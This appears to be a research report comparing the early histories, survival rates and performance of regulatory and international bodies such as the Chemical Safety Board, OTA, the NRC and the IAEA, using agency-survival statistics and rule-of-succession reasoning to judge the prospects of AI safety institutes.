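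On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. A presidential commission found that the Minerals Management Service had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling "from birth", as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports. Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the commission, said that revenue had consistently come before safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission also found that the agency's funding had stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to the Arctic research group ARCUS.

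The Interior Department replaced the agency within months, and by late 2011 it had split revenue, leasing and safety among three bodies. The disaster focused policymakers' attention much as Three Mile Island had, and it led to the same type of reform as the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission.

The agency did have a conflict of interest, but the phrase "from birth" partly reflects hindsight. Before the spill, most proposals to reorganise the agency aimed to bring more of the government's mineral work together. The FAA also had conflicting duties for 38 years while flying became much safer, so a dual mandate doesn't reliably lead to disaster.

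The agency is not known to have lost leaders, money, staff or independence in its first ten years, and nobody seems to have tried to abolish it. Its early record was calmer than the NRC's. An observer who looked only for turbulence would have missed the warning signs, which were conflicting duties and a budget that did not keep up with the industry.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial chemical accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. It has just over 40 employees and cannot enforce its recommendations, though companies tend to follow them, according to TribLive.

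The board's start was as rough as OTA's. Congress created it in 1990 but gave it no money to operate until 1998. Its first chairman, Paul Hill, gave up the post in January 2000 after a dispute with the other members over who was in charge.

The Chemical Safety Board faced more serious threats much later. President Donald Trump proposed eliminating it in five budget requests from 2017 onwards, and Congress refused each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. In 2025 the board wrote in its own budget document that it expected to start closing within months, as AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) reports. The administration argued that the board duplicated the work of two larger agencies, the same argument OTA's opponents had used.

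In January 2026 Congress gave the board $14 million to last until 30 September, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. The president's next budget again proposed no funding for it. On 31 May, five days after a chemical tank failed at a plant in Longview, Washington, the local congresswoman urged the administration to fund the board (OPB, 2026). The board was still operating then, but its future depended on the next year's spending bill.

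The board has lasted when OTA did not, probably less because of its statute than because the threat to OTA came from Congress itself, which controls the money. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) points out that a president cannot dissolve a body that exists by statute and can only ask Congress to stop funding it, but OTA had a statute too. The board also had a powerful ally in the American Chemistry Council, which represents the companies the board investigates and lobbied to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

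### Coding the five bodies

The table covers each body's first ten years, or its whole life if that was shorter. The last three rows give the longer-term outcomes.

| | UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1952 | Air navigation commission, 1922–1932 | OTA, 1974–1984 | Minerals Management Service, 1982–1992 | Chemical Safety Board, 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | No executive head | One throughout | Two directors gone by 1979 | No known forced departure | First chairman stepped down in 2000 |
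| Budget and staff | No known loss | No known loss | Budget grew; staff dipped in the late 1970s | No known loss | No known loss after a long wait for funding |
| Access | Never had any | No inspections | No known loss | Legal right to inspect | Legal right to investigate |
| Independence | No known loss | No known loss | Board members placed aides until about 1978 | No known loss | No known loss |
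| Mandate shift | None | None | Narrowing from 1979 | None | None |
| First public failure | Deadlock, 1946 | None known | Staffing row, 1977 | None known | Leadership dispute, 1999–2000 |
| Group | Turbulent | Calm | Turbulent | Calm | Turbulent |
| Survival | No | Through ICAO | No | Through successor bodies | Yes, as of May 2026 |
| Authority gained | None | Binding technical rules, but few great powers | Influence on some laws | Little before 2010 | Companies often follow its advice |
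| Performance | No agreement | Useful rules with limited reach | Good | Poor on safety | Useful investigations |

The survival row is generous because it counts an agency as surviving if it had a successor. The Minerals Management Service therefore counts as surviving, although the government abolished it for failing. The Disarmament Commission does not count as a successor to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, because it never set up the system of atomic control that the earlier commission was supposed to design.

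### How to draw up a complete list

These five cases are also a selection. Three are American, and all five were included because a disaster, a diplomatic failure or a political fight left a good record. A selection made this way is most likely to miss quiet closures. The US Bureau of Mines, which did research on mine safety and closed in 1996 after about 85 years, would have been just as eligible.

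Choosing bodies because they failed also makes it impossible to calculate how often such bodies fail. Comparing the early years of failed and successful agencies is still possible, provided that their early records did not influence the choice. That condition is only partly met here, because OTA's troubles in the 1970s are one reason for choosing it as an example.

To make a complete list, a researcher would define the class before looking at any outcomes. It might include every national or international body founded between 1919 and 2005 whose main job was to test, inspect, investigate or assess a technology. The researcher would take the names from old statutes, UN resolutions and annual government directories, because these list an agency before anyone knows how it will turn out. If there were too many bodies to study, the researcher could draw a random sample.

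One person would then code each body's first ten years from documents of the time. Another, who had not seen those codes, would judge the body's condition twenty years after its founding. Both would need a fixed rule for renamed and merged agencies. Existing statistical studies of American agencies are the closest to this design, though they record much less about each agency.

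## Statistical studies of how public agencies survive and perform

The two best-known counts of American agencies differ on how often agencies close. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that closures were rare, while Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that more than half of the agencies founded after the Second World War had ended by 1997. The results differ largely because the two studies looked at different agencies and had different rules for what counts as an ending.

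### Kaufman's survivors and Lewis's closures

Kaufman listed the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and checked which of them still existed in 1973. Only 27, or about 15 percent, had disappeared, an average of roughly 0.3 percent a year.

Lewis objects that this method misses every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, which was part of the Commerce Department from 1940 to 1958, could not appear in Kaufman's data. Agencies that last only a few years are especially likely to be missed, so the data overrepresent durable ones. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to close than those inside a cabinet department.

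Lewis instead counted agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, using the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that lists abolished bodies in an appendix. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis's article prints 62 percent. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8 percent closed in an average year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate.

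Lewis's rate is the better guide to a new agency because it includes short-lived agencies. But it may overstate the risk for agencies in general. No agency in the sample was more than 52 years old, and Lewis accepts that agencies founded before 1946 could be more durable, partly because a larger share of them were created by statute.

The sample also leaves out most bodies that resemble an AI safety institute. Lewis excluded advisory commissions, research institutions and any office too small for the directory. The US center, with a few dozen staff inside a larger agency, would probably have been too small. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) contributes 23 of the sample's 6,550 years.

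### What counts as the end of an agency

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that was only renamed, or was moved intact into a larger one, still survived. Kaufman was more lenient and counted an agency as surviving as long as an identifiable unit continued, even if its name, staff and tasks changed.

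The rules give different results for the National Biological Service, one of three Interior Department science agencies that Republicans promised in 1994 to abolish. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and kept the US Geological Survey. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey. Lewis counts it as terminated, whereas Kaufman might have counted it as surviving within the Geological Survey.

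Both rules would count the US center as a single agency under its three names. It received new instructions in 2025, but it stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept doing much of the same testing. The rules could give different results if Congress adopted a plan like the Great American AI Act, which would move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license auditors. If the center also got a fourth name, Lewis's rule would probably count it as terminated, even if all its employees stayed.

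The same problem affects the older cases. Under Lewis's rule, the American Civil Aeronautics Administration would probably count as ending in 1958, when the Federal Aviation Agency replaced it and gained new powers. The Federal Aviation Agency would not count as ending in 1967, when it moved whole into the Department of Transportation. A survival rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the rule for what counts as an ending.

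### How the risk of closure changes with age

Studies of survival usually measure a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency still open at the start of a year will close during that year. If 100 agencies open together and five close in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 5 percent. If five more close in the second year, the rate is five out of the remaining 95, or 5.3 percent. The calculation excludes agencies that have already closed, so the rate shows whether the survivors become less likely to close as they age.

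There are good reasons to expect new agencies to be closed more often than older ones. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described a "liability of newness": people in a new organisation have to learn unfamiliar roles, work with strangers and win the confidence of outsiders before they have many results to show. Anthony Downs later applied similar reasoning to government, arguing that older bureaus are safer because they have had time to gather supporters. On this view the hazard rate, or the risk of closure at a given age, is highest at the start and falls steadily.

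Theories of how politicians design agencies predict instead that an agency's risk of being abolished rises with age. The coalition that creates an agency is normally still in power the next year and will protect it, but the agency loses supporters as elections remove the coalition's members.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, propose that an agency's risk of being closed rises and then falls as it ages. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until they have seen enough of these events to be fairly sure it is bad. Very new agencies are safe because nobody knows much about them yet, and old ones are safe because most of the agencies that were going to fail badly have already done so. Scholars who study businesses have found similar patterns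 and call the delayed peak a "liability of adolescence".

To test whether the hazard rate, or the risk that a surviving agency ends, rises and then falls over time, Carpenter and Lewis reused Lewis's data, excluding agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had ended. The hazard rate rose and then fell, peaking at about five years in the simplest estimate and at about twelve in the model that Carpenter and Lewis call their best in the conclusion.

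The evidence that the risk of closure later falls is stronger than the evidence that it first rises. In the most flexible model, which estimates a separate risk for each of the first 20 years, the odds of closure in the fifth year were about double those in the first. But a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the true risks were equal. The drop after the fifth year is clearer, although the estimates return to nearly the fifth-year level in years 12, 18 and 19.

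These results count against both a steady fall and a steady rise. They are weaker evidence for the learning theory, because Carpenter and Lewis did not record scandals or failures and so could not check whether closures followed them. They concede that a mixture of the older theories would also produce a peak, if founding coalitions protected agencies for a few years and the agencies that survived the coalitions' departure then found new supporters. But they control for changes of party, which makes that explanation less likely.

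### An agency's chance of surviving from age three to age ten

An agency that has just turned three must survive seven more years to reach ten. At Lewis's average rate, it has a 96.2 percent chance of surviving each year, so its chance of reaching ten is 0.962 to the seventh power, or about 76 percent.

Carpenter and Lewis's most flexible model accounts for an agency's age. The right-hand column below applies the model's published coefficients, assuming no complete change of party control and every other factor at its mean in the data.

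| Year of life | Risk of closure, Lewis's average | Risk of closure, Carpenter and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 5th | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 6th | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 7th | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 8th | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 9th | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 10th | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Chance of surviving all seven years | 76% | 82% |

Of 100 three-year-old agencies, between 18 and 24 would close before they turned ten. Age explains little of the gap between the two estimates. The estimate of 18 is lower mainly because it describes average conditions throughout, while many real closures happened in unusual years such as wartime. It also leaves out temporary agencies.

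An individual agency's risk may differ greatly from Lewis's average. If it were twice the average in every year, the agency's chance of reaching age ten would fall to 57 percent. That figure is only a rough guide, because political conditions rarely stay the same for seven years.

### Closures follow politics more than performance

Lewis's main finding is that an agency was about 67 percent more likely to close in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president at its founding. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when different parties held them. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those the executive created alone.

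The US center has had the riskier version of all three traits since January 2025. No statute establishes it, a Republican president succeeded the Democrat who founded it, and Republicans also gained control of both houses of Congress. It is not in the worst category in Lewis's data, a complete switch from one party's control to the other's, because Republicans already held the House when the center began.

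Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians often say they are closing an agency to save money, as they did with OTA in 1995. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, relocation and handing over the work. The government also usually keeps the function, so any later savings may be small.

Unlike these American studies, a British study by James, Petrovsky and colleagues measures how well agencies did their jobs. It followed the UK's executive agencies, semi-separate units that carry out work for government departments, from 1989 to 2012. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that received a lot of media attention, and the replacements performed no better.

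Official targets are an imperfect measure of performance, since an agency can meet an easy target or miss an ambitious one. But the finding fits the closure of OTA, which did good work and lost its funding when control of Congress changed. It also means that a high closure rate doesn't show that many agencies failed at their work.

### How many international organisations have died

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 international organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. The study was checking a long-held assumption among scholars of international relations that such organisations almost never close.

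Young international organisations were less likely to die than young American agencies. Only 47 of the 561 organisations studied died within ten years of their founding. The study followed all of them for at least a decade, so about 92 percent reached the age of ten. At Lewis's average death rate, only about 68 percent of new American agencies would. But the risk for international organisations lasted longer, staying relatively high for about three decades and levelling off at around fifty years.

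Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead if it is abolished or does nothing for ten years in a row. One that changes its name or moves its headquarters remains alive unless its membership or mandate also changes substantially. The League of Nations counts as dead because the United Nations differed from it so much. By the same reasoning, the pre-war air navigation commission probably died when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) replaced it, although its work and its long-serving head carried over.

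Of the 218 organisations that died, 61 were replaced by a successor and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. These two groups make up nearly half the total. Member states dissolved 58 outright, and 48 gradually stopped operating.

Technical and scientific organisations had about a 40 percent lower risk of dying in any year than economic organisations, after allowing for region, number of members and other features. The risk was about 50 percent lower if replacement by a successor does not count as a death. Of the 19 technical bodies that existed when the First World War began, only two died during the war or the decade after it, compared with 14 of the 28 others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that technical bodies last longer because governments find their work useful and rarely fight over it.

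That last point limits how far the result applies to AI, because advanced AI may greatly affect which country is strongest, while standard postal rates and road signs have little effect. Security organisations were among the most likely to end without a successor. An agency that tests models for dangerous military uses has something in common with both security organisations and bodies that set standards.

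Larger organisations were also more likely to survive. Those that outlived the First World War averaged 14 members at its start, compared with seven for those that did not. Membership may partly be a result of success, since countries join useful organisations and leave failing ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations have died at a much lower rate than minor ones, and that only 21 major ones have died since 1815.

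The sample omits organisations that other international organisations created, on the grounds that they are not truly independent. This rule excludes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An earlier study found that such offshoots ceased to exist more often in the 1980s and early 1990s, so the 39 percent figure may understate their risk.

### Organisations that exist but do little

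Survival is weak evidence that an organisation works well. Gray (2018) studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* and found that only about 52 percent were working properly. Another 10 percent were dead, and nearly 38 percent were what Gray calls zombies, which kept their offices and remained somewhat active but made no real progress towards their goals.

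An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded with each other at least as much as an economic model predicted from their wealth, distance, language and colonial history. If it met but its members traded less than predicted, it counted as a zombie. Gray acknowledges that this test is crude. Two rich neighbours may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to their organisation, and a zombie may do useful work on something other than trade.

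Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real freedom to make policy and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. Gray had no direct data on staff quality, and instead used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees in hard postings. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana. The city was attractive when CARICOM was founded but later became poorer and more violent, and the organisation struggled to fill its senior posts.

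The hardship measure may partly reflect how poor or unstable a whole region is, but the results held up when Gray compared organisations within regions. CARICOM's example still matters for judging early records because its problem developed slowly and nothing in its first years would have revealed it.

Gray is also suspicious of name changes, because zombie organisations often rename themselves to appear rejuvenated. Central American economic integration had three names with little change in its members or mandate, and Central Asian cooperation went through five versions in about twenty years. But a new name is evidence of decline only if the work has also stalled. The UK institute, for example, had four names in under two years while it was growing quickly.

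In a more recent policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record and classifying it as alive, stagnant, changing or declining. This method suits small, new agencies better than comparing them with large, old ones. By this method, the clearest warning about the US center is that it stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026.

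### Independence and performance

*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) measured performance more directly. Several donor governments, including Britain and Australia, had graded international organisations on results, value for money and openness to outside views. Lall combined the grades for 53 organisations and asked the head of each whether, in practice, staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, and whether a single government can block a decision. Lall also added data on how much money came from sources other than governments.

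Organisations with more independence in practice performed better. Each extra point on the six-point independence index went with a performance score about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the relationship appeared in the grades of four of the five governments. Independence on paper had no clear relationship with performance in any of them. It was also only loosely related to independence in practice, so an organisation's founding documents are a poor guide to how independent it is in practice.

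Lall's explanation is that governments agree on a shared purpose when they set up an organisation, then use it to pursue their own narrower interests. Some earlier scholars worried more that international officials would escape control and serve themselves. Lall repeats his argument against that view in a later book, using a larger dataset.

The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, have almost the same members, similar goals and about 4,000 full-time staff each. Yet the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average grade among 50 organisations, while the Food and Agriculture Organization had the fifth-lowest.

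The evidence does not settle whether autonomy improves performance or governments leave an organisation alone because it already performs well. Most of the 53 organisations work on development, aid, education, health or the environment, where a donor can count vaccinations or meals. A testing agency's results are harder to count. An organisation's age had no consistent relationship with its grades, so organisations do not seem to improve just by getting older.

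If Lall is right about which way the causation runs, the US center's informal reporting to the White House matters more than its formal position in government. The distinction between formal and actual independence also fits the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which kept its legal protections in 2025 but lost independence in practice.

### What the theories imply about a troubled start

Under the liability of newness, early trouble is normal but dangerous. A young agency has few reserves, so losing its director or part of its budget could force it to close. If it survives this period, its risk of closure should fall steadily. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fits this pattern, since its members kept funding it through years of quarrels and then gave it wider powers.

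Another idea in Stinchcombe's paper, often called imprinting, leads to a gloomier forecast. Organisations tend to keep the structure that suited the time of their founding, because habits, interests and later recruits all build on it. On this view, an agency's starting terms, such as whether it has a legal right to test companies' models, matter more than temporary turbulence.

Carpenter and Lewis's learning theory implies that a quiet start is weak evidence that an agency is safe from closure, because politicians have not yet seen enough to act. A public failure should raise the risk of closure a good deal, since politicians learn something about the agency from it, but a change of leader for unrelated reasons should raise it much less. On this theory, the institutes, at three years old, would still be approaching the riskiest period.

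The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that an agency's opponents often help to design it. They may lack the votes to block it, but they can demand weak powers, slow procedures or leaders who are easy to remove. Its supporters may also add rigid rules because they expect to lose power one day. If Moe is right, early turbulence suggests that an agency has opponents who will probably return, while a calm start may only mean that its opponents already got what they wanted. ICAO began calmly, and for its first half-century it did not regularly check whether governments followed its standards.

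Gray doubts that Moe's argument works well for international organisations, since governments don't have to create one they expect to fail. That seems too strong, because governments that disliked the IAEA's inspections joined anyway for other reasons, then helped to weaken the inspectors' rights.

The US center ended up in a similar position for a different reason. Its opponents did not help design it, but they did not need to, because no statute protected it.

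No study described here tracks how agencies perform in the long run after an early change of leader or mandate. The closest evidence is the British finding that replacement agencies did no better than their predecessors, but it concerns agencies that ministers closed, not those that survived a rough start. Newer research on international organisations is mostly about survival. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death grows with the share of members that leave, but that the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival, perhaps because many such countries return after reforms. *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. An agency's first few years would give little warning of a war or an economic crisis decades later.

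## Whether early trouble predicted later effectiveness in these cases

Seven of the eleven older bodies with a coded first decade had a turbulent start. Only four of those seven still exist, while all four calm ones survive, directly or through successors. But four of the six turbulent bodies with enough evidence to judge did their work well, compared with only one of the four calm ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

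### Eleven bodies side by side

The early signs and mandate shifts in the table come from each body's first ten years, or its whole life if shorter, while the outcomes come from the full record. "Own law or treaty" means a statute or treaty created the body itself. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the two European aviation bodies are missing because their early years were not coded.

| Body and starting year | Early signs | Mandate shift | Own law or treaty | Focusing event | Survival | Authority gained | Performance |
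|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Turbulent: lost access | Redirection | Yes | Iraq, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| NRC, 1975 | Turbulent: chairman demoted | Separation | Yes | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Good |
| US aviation regulator, 1926 | Turbulent: money and staff cut | None | No | Cutting crash, 1935; Grand Canyon, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Good |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Turbulent: members tried to suspend it | None | No | None | No | No | Poor |
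| Air Safety Board, 1938 | Turbulent: abolished | None | Yes | None | No | No | Too brief to judge |
| OTA, 1974 | Turbulent: two directors lost | Narrowing | Yes | None | No | Yes | Good |
| Chemical Safety Board, 1998 | Turbulent: chairman stepped down | None | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Good |
| IPCC, 1988 | Calm | Narrowing | No | None | Yes | Yes | Good |
| ICAO, 1947 | Calm | None | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
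| Air navigation commission, 1922 | Calm | None | Yes | None | Through ICAO | No | Mixed |
| Minerals Management Service, 1982 | Calm | None | No | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Through successors | No | Poor |

Several entries could reasonably be classified differently. The IAEA counts as turbulent only if losing Western Europe to EURATOM is treated as a loss of access. The NRC and the aviation regulator would both count as calm with a different starting date, earlier for the NRC and later for the aviation regulator. OTA gets a "yes" for authority because Congress acted on some of its findings, although OTA never gained any legal power. The Chemical Safety Board's good mark for performance is based on weaker evidence than the other marks.

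The Air Safety Board is a harder case because it is classed as both turbulent and closed on the basis of one event, its closure after 22 months in President Roosevelt's reorganisation. Because of this overlap, early turbulence will always seem to predict closure in the board's case. The board counts as closed because its founders wanted investigators who were independent of the rule-makers, and that independence ended in 1940. But another agency took over its investigations at once, so the board survived under the looser rule applied to the Minerals Management Service.

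### From four successes to a likelihood ratio

People who cite the famous agencies often picture a simpler record, in which all four had early trouble and all four became effective. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case succeeds, after M successes and N failures, as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). Four successes and no failures give 5/6, or about 83 percent.

*Laplace's Rule of Succession*, by Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, sets out three conditions for the rule. Every case must have the same unknown chance of success, the cases must be independent, and every value of that chance must seem equally likely beforehand. Agencies meet these conditions badly. The NRC, the FAA and OTA all depended on the US Congress for money, so a change in attitude there could affect all three at once.

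Even where the conditions hold, a short run of successes is weak evidence that every case will succeed. Zabell (1989) discusses a version of the rule for a fixed number of cases, in which the chance that all n cases will succeed, given that the first m did, is (m + 1) / (n + 1). If the first four of 20 troubled agencies did well, the chance that all 20 will is 5/21, or about 24 percent. The next troubled agency would probably do well, but it would be rash to conclude that all of them will.

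The more serious fault in the 83 percent figure is survivorship bias, because the sample could not include failures. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes revisited three well-regarded studies in comparative politics that had selected cases by outcome. She retested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

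Suppose someone adds five bodies that failed and finds that four of them also had a turbulent start. The useful number is then the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears before success than before failure. A ratio of one means the sign carries no information. With Laplace's smoothing, the estimated rate of turbulence is 5/6 before success and 5/7 before failure, which gives a ratio of about 1.17.

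Multiplying the odds of the starting estimate by the ratio gives the new odds. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.17 to 1, or about 54 percent. Adding the failures has cut the forecast from 83 percent to 54 percent, only about 4 points above the starting estimate.

The real counts are less tidy than this example, and they differ by outcome. The next table uses the same smoothing.

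| Outcome | Turbulent starts among bodies with this outcome | Turbulent starts among the rest | Likelihood ratio | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Authority gained | 5 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Good performance | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.67 | 63% |

In these cases, agencies with troubled starts were less likely to last but more likely to do good work, though chance is enough to explain both patterns. If turbulence had nothing to do with survival, there would still be about a one in five chance that all three closed bodies had been turbulent. The evidence on performance is weaker still, since a split at least this uneven, in the same direction, would occur by chance about one time in four. Perhaps governments fight over agencies whose work matters, and such agencies also attract able staff, but the figures can be explained without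 this.

### One aviation regulator or six

The probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies it. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling the estimate a personal judgement. The next table shows how much the likelihood ratios for turbulence change with the coding.

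| Change in the coding | Ratio for survival | Ratio for good performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| The IAEA counts as calm | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| US aviation starts in 1958 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| US aviation starts in 1958 and nuclear regulation in the mid-1950s | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| US aviation counts as six agencies | 0.57 | No separate ratings |
| Replacement by a successor counts as closure | 1.09 | 1.67 |

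Choosing two defensible starting dates removes the entire apparent link between turbulence and good performance. Many people would describe the air navigation commission and the Minerals Management Service as closed, and counting them that way moves the survival ratio from below one to slightly above it.

Counting the aviation regulator as six agencies, one for each name or legal form, hardly changes the survival ratio. But it lowers the simpler figure that most people would quote, the share of turbulent bodies that survived. That share is four of seven with one aviation regulator and three of nine with six, because the split adds three short-lived aviation agencies with early troubles to the closures. The single count is still better, because six entries would count one country's politics six times.

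The rule of succession has a similar weakness when the cases are periods of time, because its answer depends on how finely one divides the record. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction. A three-year-old institute has survived three years out of three, which gives it a 57 percent chance of surviving another three under the plain rule. Counted as 36 months out of 36, the same record gives 51 percent. Both figures are much too low, since Carpenter and Lewis's estimates, based on hundreds of American agencies, imply about 90 percent for the fourth to sixth years. The rule is meant for people who know almost nothing else, so there is no reason to prefer it where a real count exists.

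### Mandate shifts, statutes and focusing events as predictors

An early change of mandate was associated with good performance somewhat more clearly than turbulence was. Three of the five good performers had their mandates changed early (the NRC, the IPCC and OTA), compared with one of the other five (the IAEA). The smoothed ratio is 2, which would raise a 50 percent estimate to 67 percent. This split is just as likely to be due to chance as the split for turbulence.

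The two cases in which an agency narrowed its work make the most sense. The IPCC lost responsibility for the climate treaty, and OTA largely gave up early warning. Both kept the work that governments or members of Congress most trusted them to do, though Congress later defunded OTA anyway. The UK institute's narrowing towards security is similar, since testing for dangerous capabilities was already its main work.

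None of these cases closely matches the US center's redirection. The IAEA changed direction early on because almost nobody wanted the fuel bank, whereas demand for the US center's original work was growing when its instructions changed.

Having its own law or treaty did not predict whether a body in the table survived. Five of the eight survivors had one, and so did two of the three closed bodies. After smoothing, both rates are 60 percent, so the ratio is one. But Lewis studied 426 American agencies and found that those created by statute were about half as likely to close as the others. His result deserves far more weight, because a real effect can easily go undetected in eleven cases.

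A statute gives an agency little protection without secure funding. The Chemical Safety Board existed in law for eight years before it could open, and OTA still exists in law without funding. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole 2015), a review of research on how governments design regulators, reports that many scholars consider self-funding more important for independence than rules against firing an agency's leaders. An agency that needs an annual appropriation still has to please the legislators who vote on it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation fund themselves. No body in the table was fully self-funded, so these cases cannot test whether self-funding matters more.

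A regulator funded by industry fees may come to depend on the companies it oversees. After the Gulf spill, critics of the Minerals Management Service blamed its weakness on its fees. But Carrigan and Poole point out that the fees came from offshore leases that were not yet producing oil or gas. The agency would have collected more by refusing permission to produce, so its funding should have made it stricter.

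The contents of a statute also matter. A law that merely established the UK institute would not have prevented the interruption in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that a power to compel companies to share models would require legislation, and even that might be hard to use against an American company whose own government had asked it to wait. An agency with a right of access may also use it badly, as the Minerals Management Service did with its power to inspect any rig.

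The IAEA, the NRC and the aviation regulator all became stronger after a focusing event. Using such events to explain how agencies gain authority is partly circular, though, because an accident counts as a focusing event only if the political system responds by changing the agency's powers. Many accidents lead to no such change, and the table leaves them out.

Focusing events are also nearly useless for forecasting. The IAEA's came 34 years after its founding and the NRC's after four. Such an event can strengthen an agency or end it, as the Gulf spill ended the Minerals Management Service. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* summarises an argument by Cary Coglianese and Christopher Carrigan that critics and lawmakers typically blame regulation first after a disaster, then change it quickly with incomplete facts. If so, an agency's fate after an accident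 depends less on its quality than on how angry people are and which reform is easiest to announce.

### Did separating promotion from oversight help?

The NRC is the only body in the table that had such a separation in its first ten years. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry", according to the NRC's *History*. Before Congress split the AEC, the agency tried to keep promotion and regulation apart internally by putting them under different managers in 1961 and in different places in 1963. The inquiry into Three Mile Island found that the split did not change the culture at once. Better performance followed the accident much more closely than it followed the separation.

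Aviation provides a cleaner test because its safety record is long and quantified. Congress removed promotion from the wording of the FAA's mandate in 1996, but this probably had little effect on the fatal accident rate. The rate halved between the 1990s and the 2000s, as it had between the 1980s and the 1990s.

The best evidence comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), which covers a larger set of 144 US federal agencies. It compares scores from 0 to 100 that the White House budget office gave the agencies' programmes between 2002 and 2008 for how far they achieved their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with some other function averaged 47.9, compared with 56.9 for the 106 that did not. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. After allowing for agencies' budgets and political leanings, the gap was about 9.5 points.

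Carrigan argues that reverse causation, with governments breaking up regulators because they perform badly, would shrink the gap, since the worst mixed agencies would disappear from the data. The gap also wasn't simply due to regulation being harder to do well, because the mixed agencies scored about the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their other ones (48.2). The 11 agencies that only regulated had the highest average of all.

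The scores are less trustworthy than the comparison. George W. Bush's administration designed them, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher. A difference in reputation as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with a gap of about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing functions.

Confusion about goals explains part of the penalty. In staff surveys, 29 percent of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. The difference is small, and the penalty remained large after Carrigan accounted for it. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies.

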